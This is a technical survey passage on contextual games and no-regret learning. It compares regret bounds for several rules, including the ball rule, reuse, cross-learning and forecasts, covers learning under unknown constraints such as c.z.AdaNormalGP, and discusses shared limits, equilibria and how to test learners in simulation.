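For a million rounds and $L_rL_p=1$, the numbers are as follows.

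| Numbers in the context, $c$ | Radius $\varepsilon$ | Balls | Rounds per ball | $T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}$ per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.32 |

The last column leaves out the factor $2\sqrt{\ln K}$, which is about 4.3 for 100 actions. With that factor, regret is guaranteed to be at most 0.04 per round when the context is one number and 0.43 when it is four numbers. There is no useful guarantee when it is ten numbers.

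The problem is even worse in ten dimensions than the table suggests. Distance is summed over all ten coordinates, so a ball of radius 0.32 covers less than three billionths of the space. If the contexts are spread evenly, more than 99% of a million contexts open a new ball, and the player chooses at random each time. The count of $(1/\varepsilon)^c$ balls is too low in four or more dimensions, but correcting it changes the constant in the bound, not the exponent.

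### What the smoothness assumption means

Sessa and colleagues assume that the best policy in hindsight is smooth. This can't be taken literally when no context repeats, because the best policy in hindsight is then the clairvoyant player, whose actions can change abruptly whenever the opponents' actions do. But the proof only needs the comparison policy to be smooth, so it bounds the player's regret relative to any smooth policy, which the player can hope to match.

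A second difficulty is that a policy with finitely many actions can't vary continuously unless it is constant. *Algorithmic Chaining and the Role of Partial Feedback in Online Nonparametric Learning* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gaillard and colleagues, 2017) compares a learner that chooses from a grid of actions with smooth policies over a continuous range of actions, such as prices. If the grid points are close enough together, rounding adds at most another $L_r\varepsilon$ to the regret per round.

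No such rounding is possible between two roads. A sensible driver takes M when there is little snow and S above some depth, so the policy jumps at that threshold. The ball rule can still handle this, because only the balls around the threshold mix mornings when different roads are better. With snow depth as the only context and a radius of 0.01, at most a few percent of mornings fall in those balls if depths are spread evenly.

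### Whether a faster rate is possible

Work after Hazan and Megiddo showed that the optimal rate under full information is $T^{(c-1)/c}$ for three or more dimensions and about $\sqrt T$ for one or two. Sessa and colleagues cite Hazan and Megiddo when they call $T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}$ optimal even for a player who knows the payoff function. But Hazan and Megiddo proved that rate only as an upper bound, and their lower bound was $T^{(c-1)/c}$, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain.

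Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues gave the first explicit algorithm that achieves it. The algorithm arranges smooth policies in a tree, with a single policy at the top and a finer selection at each level below. At every branching point, it runs Hedge over the branches beneath. Policies far down the same branch are nearly identical, so their rewards differ little and choosing among them adds little regret. The ball rule instead makes all its choices at the finest level, where each ball must consider the full range of actions.

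There is a simple reason why the rate can't be better than $T^{(c-1)/c}$. Divide the contexts into $\varepsilon^{-c}$ cells, in each of which a smooth policy can move its action up or down by about $\varepsilon$. Suppose that a coin toss decides in every round which direction pays. No learner can profit from this, but the best policy in hindsight gains about $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ over the $n = T\varepsilon^c$ rounds in a cell. Over all cells, that adds up to

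$$\varepsilon^{-c}\cdot\varepsilon\sqrt{T\varepsilon^{c}} = \varepsilon^{1-c/2}\sqrt T.$$

For $c>2$ this grows as the cells shrink, until each cell contains a single round. Then $\varepsilon = T^{-1/c}$, and the gain is $T^{(c-1)/c}$.

Leaving constants aside, this is a regret of 0.03 per round over a million rounds in four dimensions, compared with 0.1 for the ball rule. In ten dimensions it is 0.25 instead of 0.32, so even the best algorithm would do badly. A player in a contextual game could use the tree with upper confidence bounds in place of the true rewards. The tree needs rewards that change gradually with the player's action. The upper confidence bounds meet this condition, but their slope can grow in proportion to $\beta_T$, and neither paper derives a guarantee for the combination.

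The lower bound on regret is higher for learners who see only their own reward. *Contextual Bandits with Similarity Information* (Slivkins, 2009) proves that $T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}$ is the best possible rate for a fixed number of actions, up to logarithms. The proof makes one action slightly better in each region of the context space and chooses it independently, so finding it in one region doesn't help in the others. A payoff function like this has a high information gain, which makes the learning term in c.GP-MW's regret bound larger.

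### Balls of different sizes

Balls of equal size are wasteful if contexts are concentrated in a small part of the space. Slivkins's contextual zooming algorithm begins with one ball that covers all combinations of context and action. After using a ball of radius $r$ for about $16\ln T/r^2$ rounds, the algorithm opens a ball of half that radius inside it. If $T$ is a million rounds, this takes about 220 rounds for the first ball and 3,500 for one of radius 1/4. Small balls therefore appear only where contexts are frequent and rewards are high.

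In the worst case, the rate is the same as for equal balls, but it is lower in easier cases. For example, ten weather readings that always rise and fall together effectively have one dimension, and the rate for $c=1$ after a million rounds is 0.01 per round instead of 0.32.

Contextual zooming assumes that each combination of context and action has a fixed average reward, which is not true when opponents learn. Slivkins's second algorithm allows rewards to change arbitrarily. It refines only the partition of contexts and runs a standard bandit algorithm in each cell. In a game, multiplicative weights with upper confidence bounds could replace that bandit algorithm. Sessa and colleagues mention adaptive partitions as future work.

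### Reusing every round for every context

The reuse rule needs no smoothness in the contexts beyond what the kernel already assumes. Let $u_s(a,z)$ be the upper confidence bound, computed from the rewards before round $s$, for taking action $a$ in context $z$ against the moves that the others made in round $s$. After seeing $z_t$, the player takes action $a$ with probability

$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s<t}u_s(a,z_t)\big)}{\sum_b\exp\big(\eta\sum_{s<t}u_s(b,z_t)\big)}.$$

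In other words, the player replays the whole history as if today's context had applied all along.

In the example with two roads, the other driver took S, M, S and S on the first four mornings. Suppose it snows on the fifth and the player knows the true rewards. In snow, M would have earned $0.3+0.2+0.3+0.3 = 1.1$ against those moves, and S would have earned $0.5+0.7+0.5+0.5=2.2$. With $\eta=1$, the player takes S with probability 0.75. If the player kept separate weights for each kind of weather, it could use only the two snowy mornings, and the probability would be 0.67.

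The rule has a guarantee under two conditions. Contexts must be independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the player need not know. The opponents may react to everything that happened in earlier rounds, but not to the current context. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$, the regret is then at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln K}+4\beta_T\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_T},$$

where regret means pseudo-regret, a weaker measure than contextual regret. The number of contexts does not appear in the formula. For 10,000 rounds and 100 actions, the first term is 152, whether there are five contexts or infinitely many.

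As with few contexts, the proof starts by replacing true rewards with upper confidence bounds. It then introduces an imaginary context $z_0$, drawn from the same distribution as the real contexts but independently of the game. Because the opponents' moves in round $t$ and the functions $u_t$ and $p_t$ do not depend on the draw of $z_t$, replacing $z_t$ with $z_0$ leaves the expected regret of that round unchanged.

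After this replacement, every round has the same context, $z_0$. In that context, the reuse rule assigns the same probabilities as multiplicative weights applied to $u_1(\cdot,z_0),\dots,u_T(\cdot,z_0)$. The standard bound of $\sqrt{(T\ln K)/2}$ holds for each possible $z_0$, so it also holds on average.

The rule takes more computation because the player has to re-evaluate the history whenever a new context arrives. Over 10,000 rounds with 100 actions, the player computes about five billion upper confidence bounds. If the possible contexts are few and known, the player can instead keep a running total for each pair of action and context and update every total after each round.

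### Pseudo-regret and expected regret

Pseudo-regret and expected regret differ in whether the benchmark policy can benefit from luck:

$$\text{pseudo-regret} = \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(\pi(z_t))-r_t(a_t)\big],\qquad \text{expected regret} = \mathbb{E}\,\max_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(\pi(z_t))-r_t(a_t)\big].$$

Pseudo-regret compares the player with the policy that is best on average, while expected regret compares the player with the policy that turned out to be best after the random draws.

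For example, suppose an opponent chooses L or R by tossing a fair coin, the player earns 1 for matching the opponent's choice and 0 otherwise, and no context repeats. Every policy earns 1/2 per round on average, so the pseudo-regret is zero whatever the player does. But because no context repeats, some policy matches every toss in hindsight and earns 1 per round, so the expected regret is always $T/2$.

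If there are $|\mathcal{Z}|$ equally common contexts, the best policy in hindsight gains about $0.4\sqrt{T|\mathcal{Z}|}$ by luck, or 400 for 10,000 rounds and 100 contexts. Contextual regret compares the reuse rule with this policy, so it must depend on the number of contexts. The reuse rule avoids that dependence only when it is compared with a benchmark that can't gain from luck.

### When the opponents react to the context

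The reuse rule fails if the opponents' moves depend on the context. Suppose the context is a fair coin flip, and the opponent plays L on heads and R on tails. The player earns 1 for matching the opponent's move and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to play L on heads and R on tails, which earns 1 in every round.

A player using the reuse rule adds up what L and R would have earned over all past rounds. The context doesn't affect the payoffs directly, so these totals are the same for heads and tails, and the player takes L with the same probability $p$ in both cases. It earns

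$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12$$

per round, whatever $p$ is. The regret is $T/2$, and more data does not help.

A player that keeps separate weights for each context learns this game almost immediately. On heads, only L earns anything, so its lead in total payoff grows each time heads comes up. If the player knows the payoffs and uses the learning rates of c.GP-MW, it loses about two rounds in expectation over the whole game.

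The replay is misleading because it puts the opponent's tails move in a heads round, which never happens. The same mistake is likely whenever the context is public. Drivers all change their routes when they see snow, so traffic recorded on clear mornings is a poor guide to traffic in snow. The rule can still do well in such games, as it did in Sessa and colleagues' traffic simulation, but the theorem does not cover them.

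Even when a player's context is private, a rival's actions can be correlated with it. Two advertisers may each know only their own value for showing an ad to a particular person, but if that person buys often, both values are probably high. The rival then tends to bid more when the player's value is high, without seeing that value.

### Cross-learning from one's own reward

The reuse rule requires a player to see the others' actions, but in some games a player can transfer evidence between contexts without seeing those actions. Suppose a bidder in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, wins an item worth 10 to it with a bid of 4 and earns 6. It knows that the same bid would have earned 3 if the item had been worth 7. *Contextual Bandits with Cross-Learning* (Balseiro, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2018) calls this cross-learning. In each round, the player learns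 what its chosen action would have earned in every context, but nothing about the other actions.

Their method, EXP3.CL, runs a copy of Exp3 for each context and updates all the copies after every round. Its estimate for the action played is

$$\hat r_t(a,z)=\frac{r_t(a,z)}{q_t(a)},\qquad q_t(a)=\sum_{z'}P(z')\,p_t(a\mid z'),$$

and zero for the other actions. The denominator $q_t(a)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ averaged over contexts. If the bidder almost never bids 4 when the item is worth 5, but bids 4 in a fifth of all auctions, then it divides by 0.2 instead of by a tiny number.

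In the regret proof for Exp3, the quantity that brings in the number of actions is the average squared estimate. With the new denominator, its average over contexts is at most

$$\sum_z P(z)\sum_a\frac{p_t(a\mid z)}{q_t(a)}=\sum_a\frac{q_t(a)}{q_t(a)}=K,$$

so the pseudo-regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\log K}$ for any number of contexts.

Computing $q_t(a)$ requires knowing the distribution of contexts. Without it, Balseiro and colleagues could guarantee only regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For ten actions and a million rounds, this expression is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for $\sqrt{KT}$. *Optimal cross-learning for contextual bandits with unknown context distributions* (Schneider and Zimmert, 2024) achieves regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the distribution.

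Averaging over the contexts seen so far fails because small errors in a small denominator cause large errors in the estimate, and because those contexts have already influenced the probabilities that the player wants to average. Schneider and Zimmert divide the game into blocks of roughly $\sqrt{KT}$ rounds. For each block, the player fixes a snapshot of its policy one block in advance, then estimates the averages for that snapshot from the contexts in the intervening block, which did not influence the snapshot. During the block itself, the player randomly discards some of its feedback to keep its chance of using feedback on each action constant.

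Their guarantee assumes an adversary fixes all rewards before play begins, so it does not cover opponents who react to the player. The reuse rule allows such reactions and doesn't need the distribution of contexts, because it fills in a reward for every action and so doesn't have to reweight the observed rewards.

Cross-learning has the same weakness as the reuse rule. Balseiro and colleagues prove that if both contexts and rewards can follow any pattern, regret is at least of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{Z}|KT}$, the same as with a separate learner for each context. In their example, the contexts appear one after another in long blocks, and during each block the rewards in all other contexts are zero, so seeing those rewards doesn't help. If each action's reward in each context is instead drawn from a fixed distribution, regret is again about $\sqrt{KT}$, whatever pattern the contexts follow.

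They also study a compromise in which evidence transfers only between similar contexts. Suppose 100 possible values fall into ten groups, and rivals behave the same way for every value in a group. When reward distributions are fixed, regret is about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times that of full cross-learning, compared with ten times for a separate learner at each value. On data from a real first-price ad exchange, full cross-learning beat standard contextual bandit methods, even though values and rival bids were probably somewhat correlated.

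### When the player has only a forecast

A driver often has to choose a route based on a weather forecast, before seeing the actual weather. *Prediction-aware Learning in Multi-agent Systems* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) studies games where every player predicts the context, acts, and then learns the true context and what each of its actions would have earned.

Capitaine and colleagues illustrate the value of predictions with a game in which one action earns 1, the other earns 0, and the two swap places every round. Earlier regret bounds for changing games depend on how much the game changes, so here they grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, even though the pattern is trivial to predict. The paper's algorithm, POMWU, adapts a variant of multiplicative weights to predicted contexts. If all players use it, its guarantees match those for an unchanging game, up to a factor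 that grows polynomially with the number of wrong predictions. The analysis assumes finitely many contexts and full-information feedback.

For a single player using c.GP-MW with few contexts, the regret from wrong forecasts is easy to bound. The player draws its action from the weights of the predicted context and, after the round, updates the weights of the true context. A wrong forecast lowers the reward by at most 1, the largest possible reward, so $M$ wrong forecasts add at most $M$ to the regret. If 5% of forecasts are wrong, the average regret may never fall below 0.05.

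A player can do better by instead keeping weights for each forecast and using the true context only to estimate payoffs. Suppose the other driver always takes S, and it snows on 60% of the mornings with a forecast of snow. When snow is forecast, M earns $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.3=0.54$ on average, while S earns 0.5. A driver who takes the best road for snow whenever snow is forecast would choose S and do worse. With weights for each forecast, the driver learns to take M. The proof for few contexts still works with forecasts in place of contexts in the weights, and it bounds regret against the best rule from forecasts to actions, with no extra term for wrong forecasts.

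### Choosing among the rules

A player who doesn't know whether the opponents react to the context can run several rules at once. In each round, every rule proposes probabilities for the actions. After the round, the player uses the upper confidence bounds to estimate what each proposal would have earned on average, and a second layer of multiplicative weights uses these estimates to choose which rule to follow.

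By the standard bound, choosing between two rules over 10,000 rounds adds at most 59 to the regret, and choosing among ten adds at most 107. The player can therefore include the ball rule with several radii, without needing to know $L_r$ and $L_p$. In the coin game, the second layer would soon choose separate weights more often than the reuse rule.

The last column of the table shows the regret from choosing actions. All the rules except cross-learning also have the term for learning the payoff function.

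| Situation | Rule | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| There are few contexts, and each is common | Separate weights per context | $\sqrt{T\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert\log K}$ |
| Contexts are many, but a few numbers describe them, and similar contexts call for similar actions | Ball rule | $T^{(c+1)/(c+2)}\sqrt{\log K}$ |
| Contexts are random and unrelated to the others' current actions, which the player sees afterwards | Reuse rule | $\sqrt{T\log K}$ (pseudo-regret) |
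| Contexts are random and unrelated to the others' actions, which stay hidden, but the player can work out what its action would have earned in other contexts | Cross-learning | $\sqrt{TK}$ (pseudo-regret, up to logarithms) |
| The player has only a forecast when it acts and learns the context later | Separate weights per forecast | $\sqrt{T\lvert\mathcal{Z}\rvert\log K}$, relative to the best rule from forecasts to actions |
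| Contexts rarely repeat, have many dimensions, and influence the others' actions | None with a useful guarantee | Close to $T$ |

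## When some actions are forbidden and the limits are unknown

Some players must respect limits while seeking rewards. A truck can be too loud for a residential street, and a cheap heating schedule can leave the rooms too cold. Often a player can learn a limit only by acting and measuring the result. Maddux and Kamgarpour extend contextual games to include these unknown limits.

### Regret and violation

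Each player has $q$ constraint functions $g_1,\dots,g_q$ that depend on its own action and the context, and action $a$ is allowed in context $z$ if $g_j(a,z)\le 0$ for every $j$. The player does not know these functions, but after each round it also sees a noisy measurement of each $g_j$ for the action it took. Maddux and Kamgarpour assume that every context that comes up has at least one allowed action, and that each constraint function has a bounded norm under a known kernel.

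Constrained contextual regret compares the player with the best policy that takes only allowed actions:

$$R_c^{\text{con}}(T)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{allowed}}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(\pi(z_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(a_t).$$

The cumulative violation of limit $j$ is

$$V_j(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\,g_j(a_t,z_t)\}.$$

A method is no-violation if $V_j(T)/T$ tends to zero for every limit.

Suppose the driver in the two-road example has a truck that is quieter in snow, and the constraint value is the amount by which the truck's noise exceeds the road's limit.

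| Weather | Noise above the limit on M | Noise above the limit on S |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Snow | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Over the four mornings, the best policy without limits earned 3.0 by taking M when it was clear and S when it snowed. M is now forbidden in clear weather, so the best allowed policy takes S every morning and earns 2.2. A driver who keeps to the old policy has a constrained contextual regret of $2.2-3.0=-0.8$ and a violation of 0.2. Since a player can make its regret negative by violating the limits, regret means little here unless the violation is reported with it.

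Adding up the constraint values gives $0.1+0.1-0.2-0.2=-0.2$, which looks acceptable even though the truck was too loud on both clear mornings. Cumulative violation counts a quiet morning as zero, because people woken on Monday gain nothing from extra quiet on Tuesday. The plain sum suits a money budget better, since the player can spend one day's savings the next day.

Many papers on constrained bandits, including *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025), require only that the player's mixture of actions meets the limit on average. Suppose one action earns 0.9 and exceeds the limit by 0.2, while another earns 0.5 and stays 0.2 below it. An even mixture meets the limit on average and earns 0.7. Maddux and Kamgarpour's benchmark earns only 0.5, because each action must meet the limit.

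### The algorithm

Maddux and Kamgarpour's algorithm, c.z.AdaNormalGP, runs a separate kernel regression for each constraint function and computes a lower confidence bound,

$$l_{j,t}(a,z)=\mu_{j,t-1}(a,z)-\beta_{j,t}\,\sigma_{j,t-1}(a,z).$$

Low values are good here, so the lower bound is the optimistic estimate. With few contexts, a round goes as follows.

1. The player sees $z_t$ and treats an action as available if $l_{j,t}(a,z_t)\le0$ for every limit $j$.
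2. It draws one of the available actions, with probabilities proportional to the weights it keeps for this context.
3. After the round, it computes the upper confidence bounds $u_t(a)$ on the rewards, as in c.GP-MW, but updates the weights of the available actions only.
4. It adds the new measurements, including the constraint values, to its data.

At the start, every lower bound is below zero, so every action is available. The player drops an action only when its lower bound, the optimistic estimate, exceeds a limit. A dropped action can become available again, because $\beta_{j,t}$ rises over time and measurements of similar actions can lower an estimate.

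A changing list of actions makes reward totals misleading. An action that earned 0.9 in each of the 100 rounds when it was available has a total of 90, while one that earned 0.5 in all 1,000 rounds has 500, so multiplicative weights would favor the worse action. This is the "sleeping experts" problem, in which some options are asleep in some rounds. The solution is to compare each action with the player's own average, $\bar u_t$, using only the rounds when the action was awake. For each context, the player keeps two sums over those rounds:

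$$D(a)=\sum_{t\,:\,a\text{ awake}}\big(u_t(a)-\bar u_t\big),\qquad C(a)=\sum_{t\,:\,a\text{ awake}}\big|u_t(a)-\bar u_t\big|.$$

The weights come from AdaNormalHedge, a method that Luo and Schapire (2015) introduced in *Achieving All with No Parameters*:

$$w(a)=\tfrac12\left[\exp\!\Big(\frac{\max\{0,D(a)+1\}^2}{3(C(a)+1)}\Big)-\exp\!\Big(\frac{\max\{0,D(a)-1\}^2}{3(C(a)+1)}\Big)\right].$$

An untried action has $D=C=0$ and a weight of 0.20. An action with $D=2$ and $C=4$ has a weight of 0.38, and one with $D=-0.5$ and $C=4$ has a weight of 0.008. If these three are the only available actions, the player takes them with probabilities 0.34, 0.65 and 0.01. The player has no learning rate to set.

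Ordinary multiplicative weights also works with a small change. In each round, the player credits every sleeping action with $\bar u_t$, the player's own average reward, so that sleeping neither helps nor harms the action. Maddux and Kamgarpour call this version c.z.HedgeGP.

### What the guarantee costs

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of c.z.AdaNormalGP satisfies

$$R_c^{\text{con}}(T)\le\sqrt{3T|\mathcal Z|\big(\ln K+\ln b_T+\ln(1+\ln K)\big)}+\sqrt{\tfrac12T\ln(2/\delta)}+4\beta_{0,T}\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_{0,T}},$$

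and every limit satisfies $V_j(T)\le4\beta_{j,T}\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma_{j,T}}$. Here $b_T$ is at most $\frac52+\frac32\ln(1+T)$, the index 0 refers to the payoff function, and $\lambda\ge1$.

The violation bound follows from the test for availability. An action passes only if the lower bound on its constraint value is at most zero, and its true constraint value is at most $2\beta\sigma$ above that bound, so it violates the constraint by at most $2\beta\sigma$. The sum of these uncertainties is bounded, as it is for payoffs. The regret bound holds because, with high probability, the best allowed policy's actions pass the test in every round and so are always available.

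We can see how large each term is by taking the game used earlier for c.GP-MW, with 10,000 rounds, 100 actions and five contexts, and adding one limit with an information gain of 5.

| Source | c.z.AdaNormalGP | c.z.HedgeGP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,170 | 480 |
| Random sampling | 136 | 136 |
| Learning the payoffs | 1,943 | 1,943 |
| Total regret | 3,249 | 2,559 |
| Violation of the limit | 1,282 | 1,282 |

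The bound for c.GP-MW without limits was 2,543, so not knowing the limit adds almost nothing to the regret bound for c.z.HedgeGP. It does, however, lead to violations, which may average 0.13 per round. The information gain for a limit does not grow with the number of players, because it depends only on the player's own action and the context.

The calculation uses $\lambda=1$, whereas Maddux and Kamgarpour set $\lambda$ to the noise variance. Their formula for $\beta$ fits $\lambda$ near 1, so their choice makes the intervals too narrow when the noise level is below 1.

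Actions that break a limit only slightly can cause the most total violation. Suppose the kernel treats an action as unrelated to all others, $\beta=2$ and $\lambda=1$, and the average of the measurements equals the true value.

| Amount above the limit | Uses before the player drops the action | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 401 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 10,001 | 200 |

With many contexts, the player can use the same weights within each ball of similar contexts, as in the ball rule. Maddux and Kamgarpour prove a regret bound of the same order as before, but only for limits that do not depend on the context. Their proof compares the player with the best action at the ball's center, which might be forbidden elsewhere in the ball if the limits varied with the context. The violation bound holds even for limits that depend on the context, because the player tests each action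 in the actual context.

If every player uses a no-regret, no-violation method, the record of their joint play approaches a constrained contextual coarse correlated equilibrium. Such an equilibrium assigns each context a probability distribution over joint actions and meets two conditions. First, the average violation is zero. Violations cannot cancel, so the distribution gives forbidden actions zero probability in every context that occurred. Second, no player gains by switching in advance to a policy that takes only allowed actions. After $T$ rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most the largest average regret or violation of any player.

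### The experiments

Maddux and Kamgarpour simulated three buildings, each heated by its own heat pump. In each of 500 rounds, a building chose the strength of its controller's response, its daytime target temperature and the hour when it switched to the night setting. The simulator then ran two days of heating. The price of electricity rose with the three buildings' total consumption, so each building's cost depended on the others. There was a limit on how far the room temperature could stray from its target at night.

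The paper compares the constrained method with GP-MW, which ignores the limit. It shows results for one building, based on 1,000 settings drawn from the weights that each method had learned. At night, the average temperature stayed within the comfort range under the constrained method but fell below it under GP-MW. GP-MW had lower energy costs than any allowed setting could achieve. The constrained method came close to the lowest allowed cost, which was found by trying every setting.

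Some settings may have taken the temperature outside the range even though the average was within it. The 500 rounds would take 1,000 days of heating, nearly three years, in a real building. The experiment also had no contexts, although outdoor weather would be an obvious one.

The second experiment did have contexts. Three players with seven actions each played random games with five contexts for 1,000 rounds. Player 1 used one of five methods, and the other two players moved at random. The two methods that used the context, c.GP-MW and c.z.AdaNormalGP, had lower regret than their versions without it. The methods that learned the limits stopped violating them after a few rounds, while GP-MW and c.GP-MW continued to. In these games the context changed the rewards but not the limits, so neither experiment tests limits that vary with the context.

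### When a single violation is too many

The guarantee allows violations, which are likely early on, when every action is still available. That may be tolerable if a violation means a chilly room, but not if a robot is working near people. A cautious player would instead take an action only if the upper confidence bound on its constraint value is at most zero. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses the resulting pessimistic set for a single learner, which samples only inside it.

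A pessimistic player needs a safe action to start from. Suppose it knows one action whose constraint value is −0.5, and uses a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 1 and $\beta=2$. An action at distance $d$ has similarity $\rho=e^{-d^2/2}$ to the safe one, and the upper bound on its constraint value is $-0.5\rho+2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This bound is below zero only if $d$ is less than about 0.25, so the player must explore in small steps. If the best allowed action lies beyond a forbidden region, the player may never reach it, and its regret then grows in proportion to $T$.

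Genalti and colleagues give an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps a single learner within its limits in every round, if the learner knows in advance a strategy that meets them with room to spare. The algorithm mixes this safe strategy with the one it would otherwise choose. Its regret includes a term that grows with the gap in losses between the safe strategy and the best one, and they prove that such a term is unavoidable. But the limits apply to the average over the learner's random choice, so a strategy that takes a dangerous action once in a hundred rounds can still meet them.

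*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that all the policies its algorithm tries stay within the limits with probability at least $1-T\delta$, where $T$ is the number of iterations. For this bound to guarantee 99% confidence over 10,000 iterations, $\delta$ must be at most one in a million. This result is also for a single learner.

### When players share a limit

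Maddux and Kamgarpour exclude limits that players share and leave them to future work. For example, if a bridge can safely carry at most ten trucks, whether a driver is allowed to use it depends on what the other drivers do in the same round, which the driver cannot see in advance.

From one player's point of view, a shared limit can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 result by Mannor and others that no method can then keep both regret and violation sublinear if the benchmark has to meet the limit only on average over the whole game. The paper's algorithm has regret and violation of order $\sqrt T+C$, where $C$ measures how much the limits vary, when the player learns every action's loss and constraint values. If one action's constraint value shifts by 0.1 in 100 rounds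 and is otherwise fixed, $C$ is at most 10. If the player learns only about the action it took, the regret rises to order $\sqrt T+C\sqrt T$.

The problem is easier if the player is compared only with policies that would never have broken the limit. Suppose constraint values are at most 1, and the player drops an action for good in a given context once the lower confidence bound on its constraint value, computed with the others' actual moves, exceeds zero. Each pair of action and context triggers this rule at most once, so these rounds add at most $K|\mathcal Z|$ to the total violation. The other rounds add at most $4\beta\sqrt{\lambda T\gamma}$. The sleeping-experts argument then bounds regret against this benchmark. The benchmark can be poor, though, because a single crowded morning excludes every policy that would have used the bridge that day.

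Shared limits also make equilibria harder to find. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that, under such limits, computing even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general games. In their proof, the limits force pairs of players to take each action equally often, so the correlated equilibria encode the Nash equilibria of another game. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023) gives an example in which the average of two equilibria is not an equilibrium.

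Positive results need more structure. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its strategy. If the players start from a joint strategy that meets the limits and know the exact gradients of their rewards and of the limits, they can come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium, and the number of steps needed is of order $\epsilon^{-3}$. Finding such a starting point can be intractable.

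A manager can also steer the players by adjusting prices such as tolls. *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games* (Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos, 2024) shows that the manager needs to observe only how far the players exceed the shared limits, which must be linear. The error shrinks at nearly $t^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The players must adjust their actions using the slopes of their own rewards, which they would first have to estimate if they didn't know their payoff functions.

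## Testing a learner in simulation

A proof limits how badly a learner can do in any game of a given size. To find out how the learner does in one particular game, or whether the code contains a mistake, someone has to run it and measure its contextual regret. That calculation needs the true payoff function, so the game has to be simulated.

After the last round, the experimenter calculates the regret separately for each context. Using the learner's expected reward under its probabilities $p_t$ instead of the reward of the action it drew helps, because luck in the draws can shift the result by about 100 over 10,000 rounds.

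A player in a real game can compute an upper limit on its own regret. It uses its final upper confidence bounds in place of the alternatives' unknown rewards, then subtracts the rewards it observed, whose noise mostly averages out. The limit holds only if the kernel and the width of the bounds are right, which is often uncertain.

### Four learners to compare with

A regret curve means little without other curves next to it. Four comparisons cover most of what a player wants to know.

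| Comparison | What the gap shows |
|---|---|
| Hedge with the true payoffs and separate weights for each context | The cost of not knowing the payoff function |
| The same learner without the context | The benefit of using the context |
| S-Exp3, which learns only from its own reward | The benefit of seeing the others' actions and of assuming similar payoffs for similar situations |
| A fixed rule, such as the shortest route on empty roads | The benefit of learning at all |

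In the game with two roads and four equally common kinds of morning, a learner that ignores the weather can approach an average of 0.575 a morning in the long run but not beat it. A driver who always takes M earns the same without learning anything. A working contextual learner approaches 0.75.

Each comparison should change only one thing. If Hedge ignored the context while the learner used it, the learner's loss from having to estimate payoffs and its gain from using the context would partly cancel. The 2020 experiment by Sessa and colleagues has a similar flaw. Its context-blind learner, GP-MW, leaves road capacities out of both its weights and its kernel, so it ignores the context when choosing and also estimates payoffs badly. A learner with capacities in its kernel but a single set of weights would have separated the two effects.

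Exp3 is a weak baseline for a method that uses a kernel. Iwazaki's kernelized Exp3 would be a fairer one, because the remaining performance gap would come mainly from seeing the other players' actions. It appeared in 2026, after the experiments on GP-MW and c.GP-MW.

Regret is harder to compare across learners when opponents react, because each learner then faces different moves. Suppose one learner earns 0.50 per round when its best policy would have earned 0.55, and another earns 0.60 when its best policy would have earned 0.70. The first learner has half the regret of the second, 0.05 per round against 0.10, but it also earns less. Experimenters should therefore report rewards alongside regret.

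### Random games

In the 2019 random games, where GP-MW beat Exp3.P, Sessa and colleagues drew the payoffs from a Gaussian process with a length scale of 6 and added noise as large as the typical spread of the payoffs. Each player had 30 actions, which gives 900 pairs of actions, so a learner that treated the pairs as unrelated could not try each one even once in 200 rounds.

Against an opponent who moved at random, Hedge with noiseless full information had lower regret than both GP-MW and Exp3.P. When GP-MW played against Exp3.P, the two players had the same payoff matrix, so this adaptive opponent gained nothing by lowering GP-MW's payoff.

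Li and colleagues made the test harder in one respect by drawing every entry of the payoff matrix independently between −1 and 1. A learner therefore can't use one entry to predict another, and can do no better than average the rewards it has seen for each pair of actions. They ran zero-sum games of up to 100 by 100 actions for ten million rounds and repeated each 100 times. In the 50-by-50 games, their best method, optimistic sampling with regret matching, reached an average regret of 0.1 in less than a tenth of the rounds that Exp3 needed.

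That advantage came entirely from seeing the opponent's moves, and it shrank as the games grew. Over ten million rounds, regret grew in proportion to the number of actions for optimistic sampling with multiplicative weights, but only in proportion to its square root for Exp3. Measurements on games with 2 to 100 actions matched these rates almost exactly. If the trend continues, Exp3 will have lower regret in a large enough game, so estimating the payoff function eventually stops being worthwhile in games without similar payoffs.

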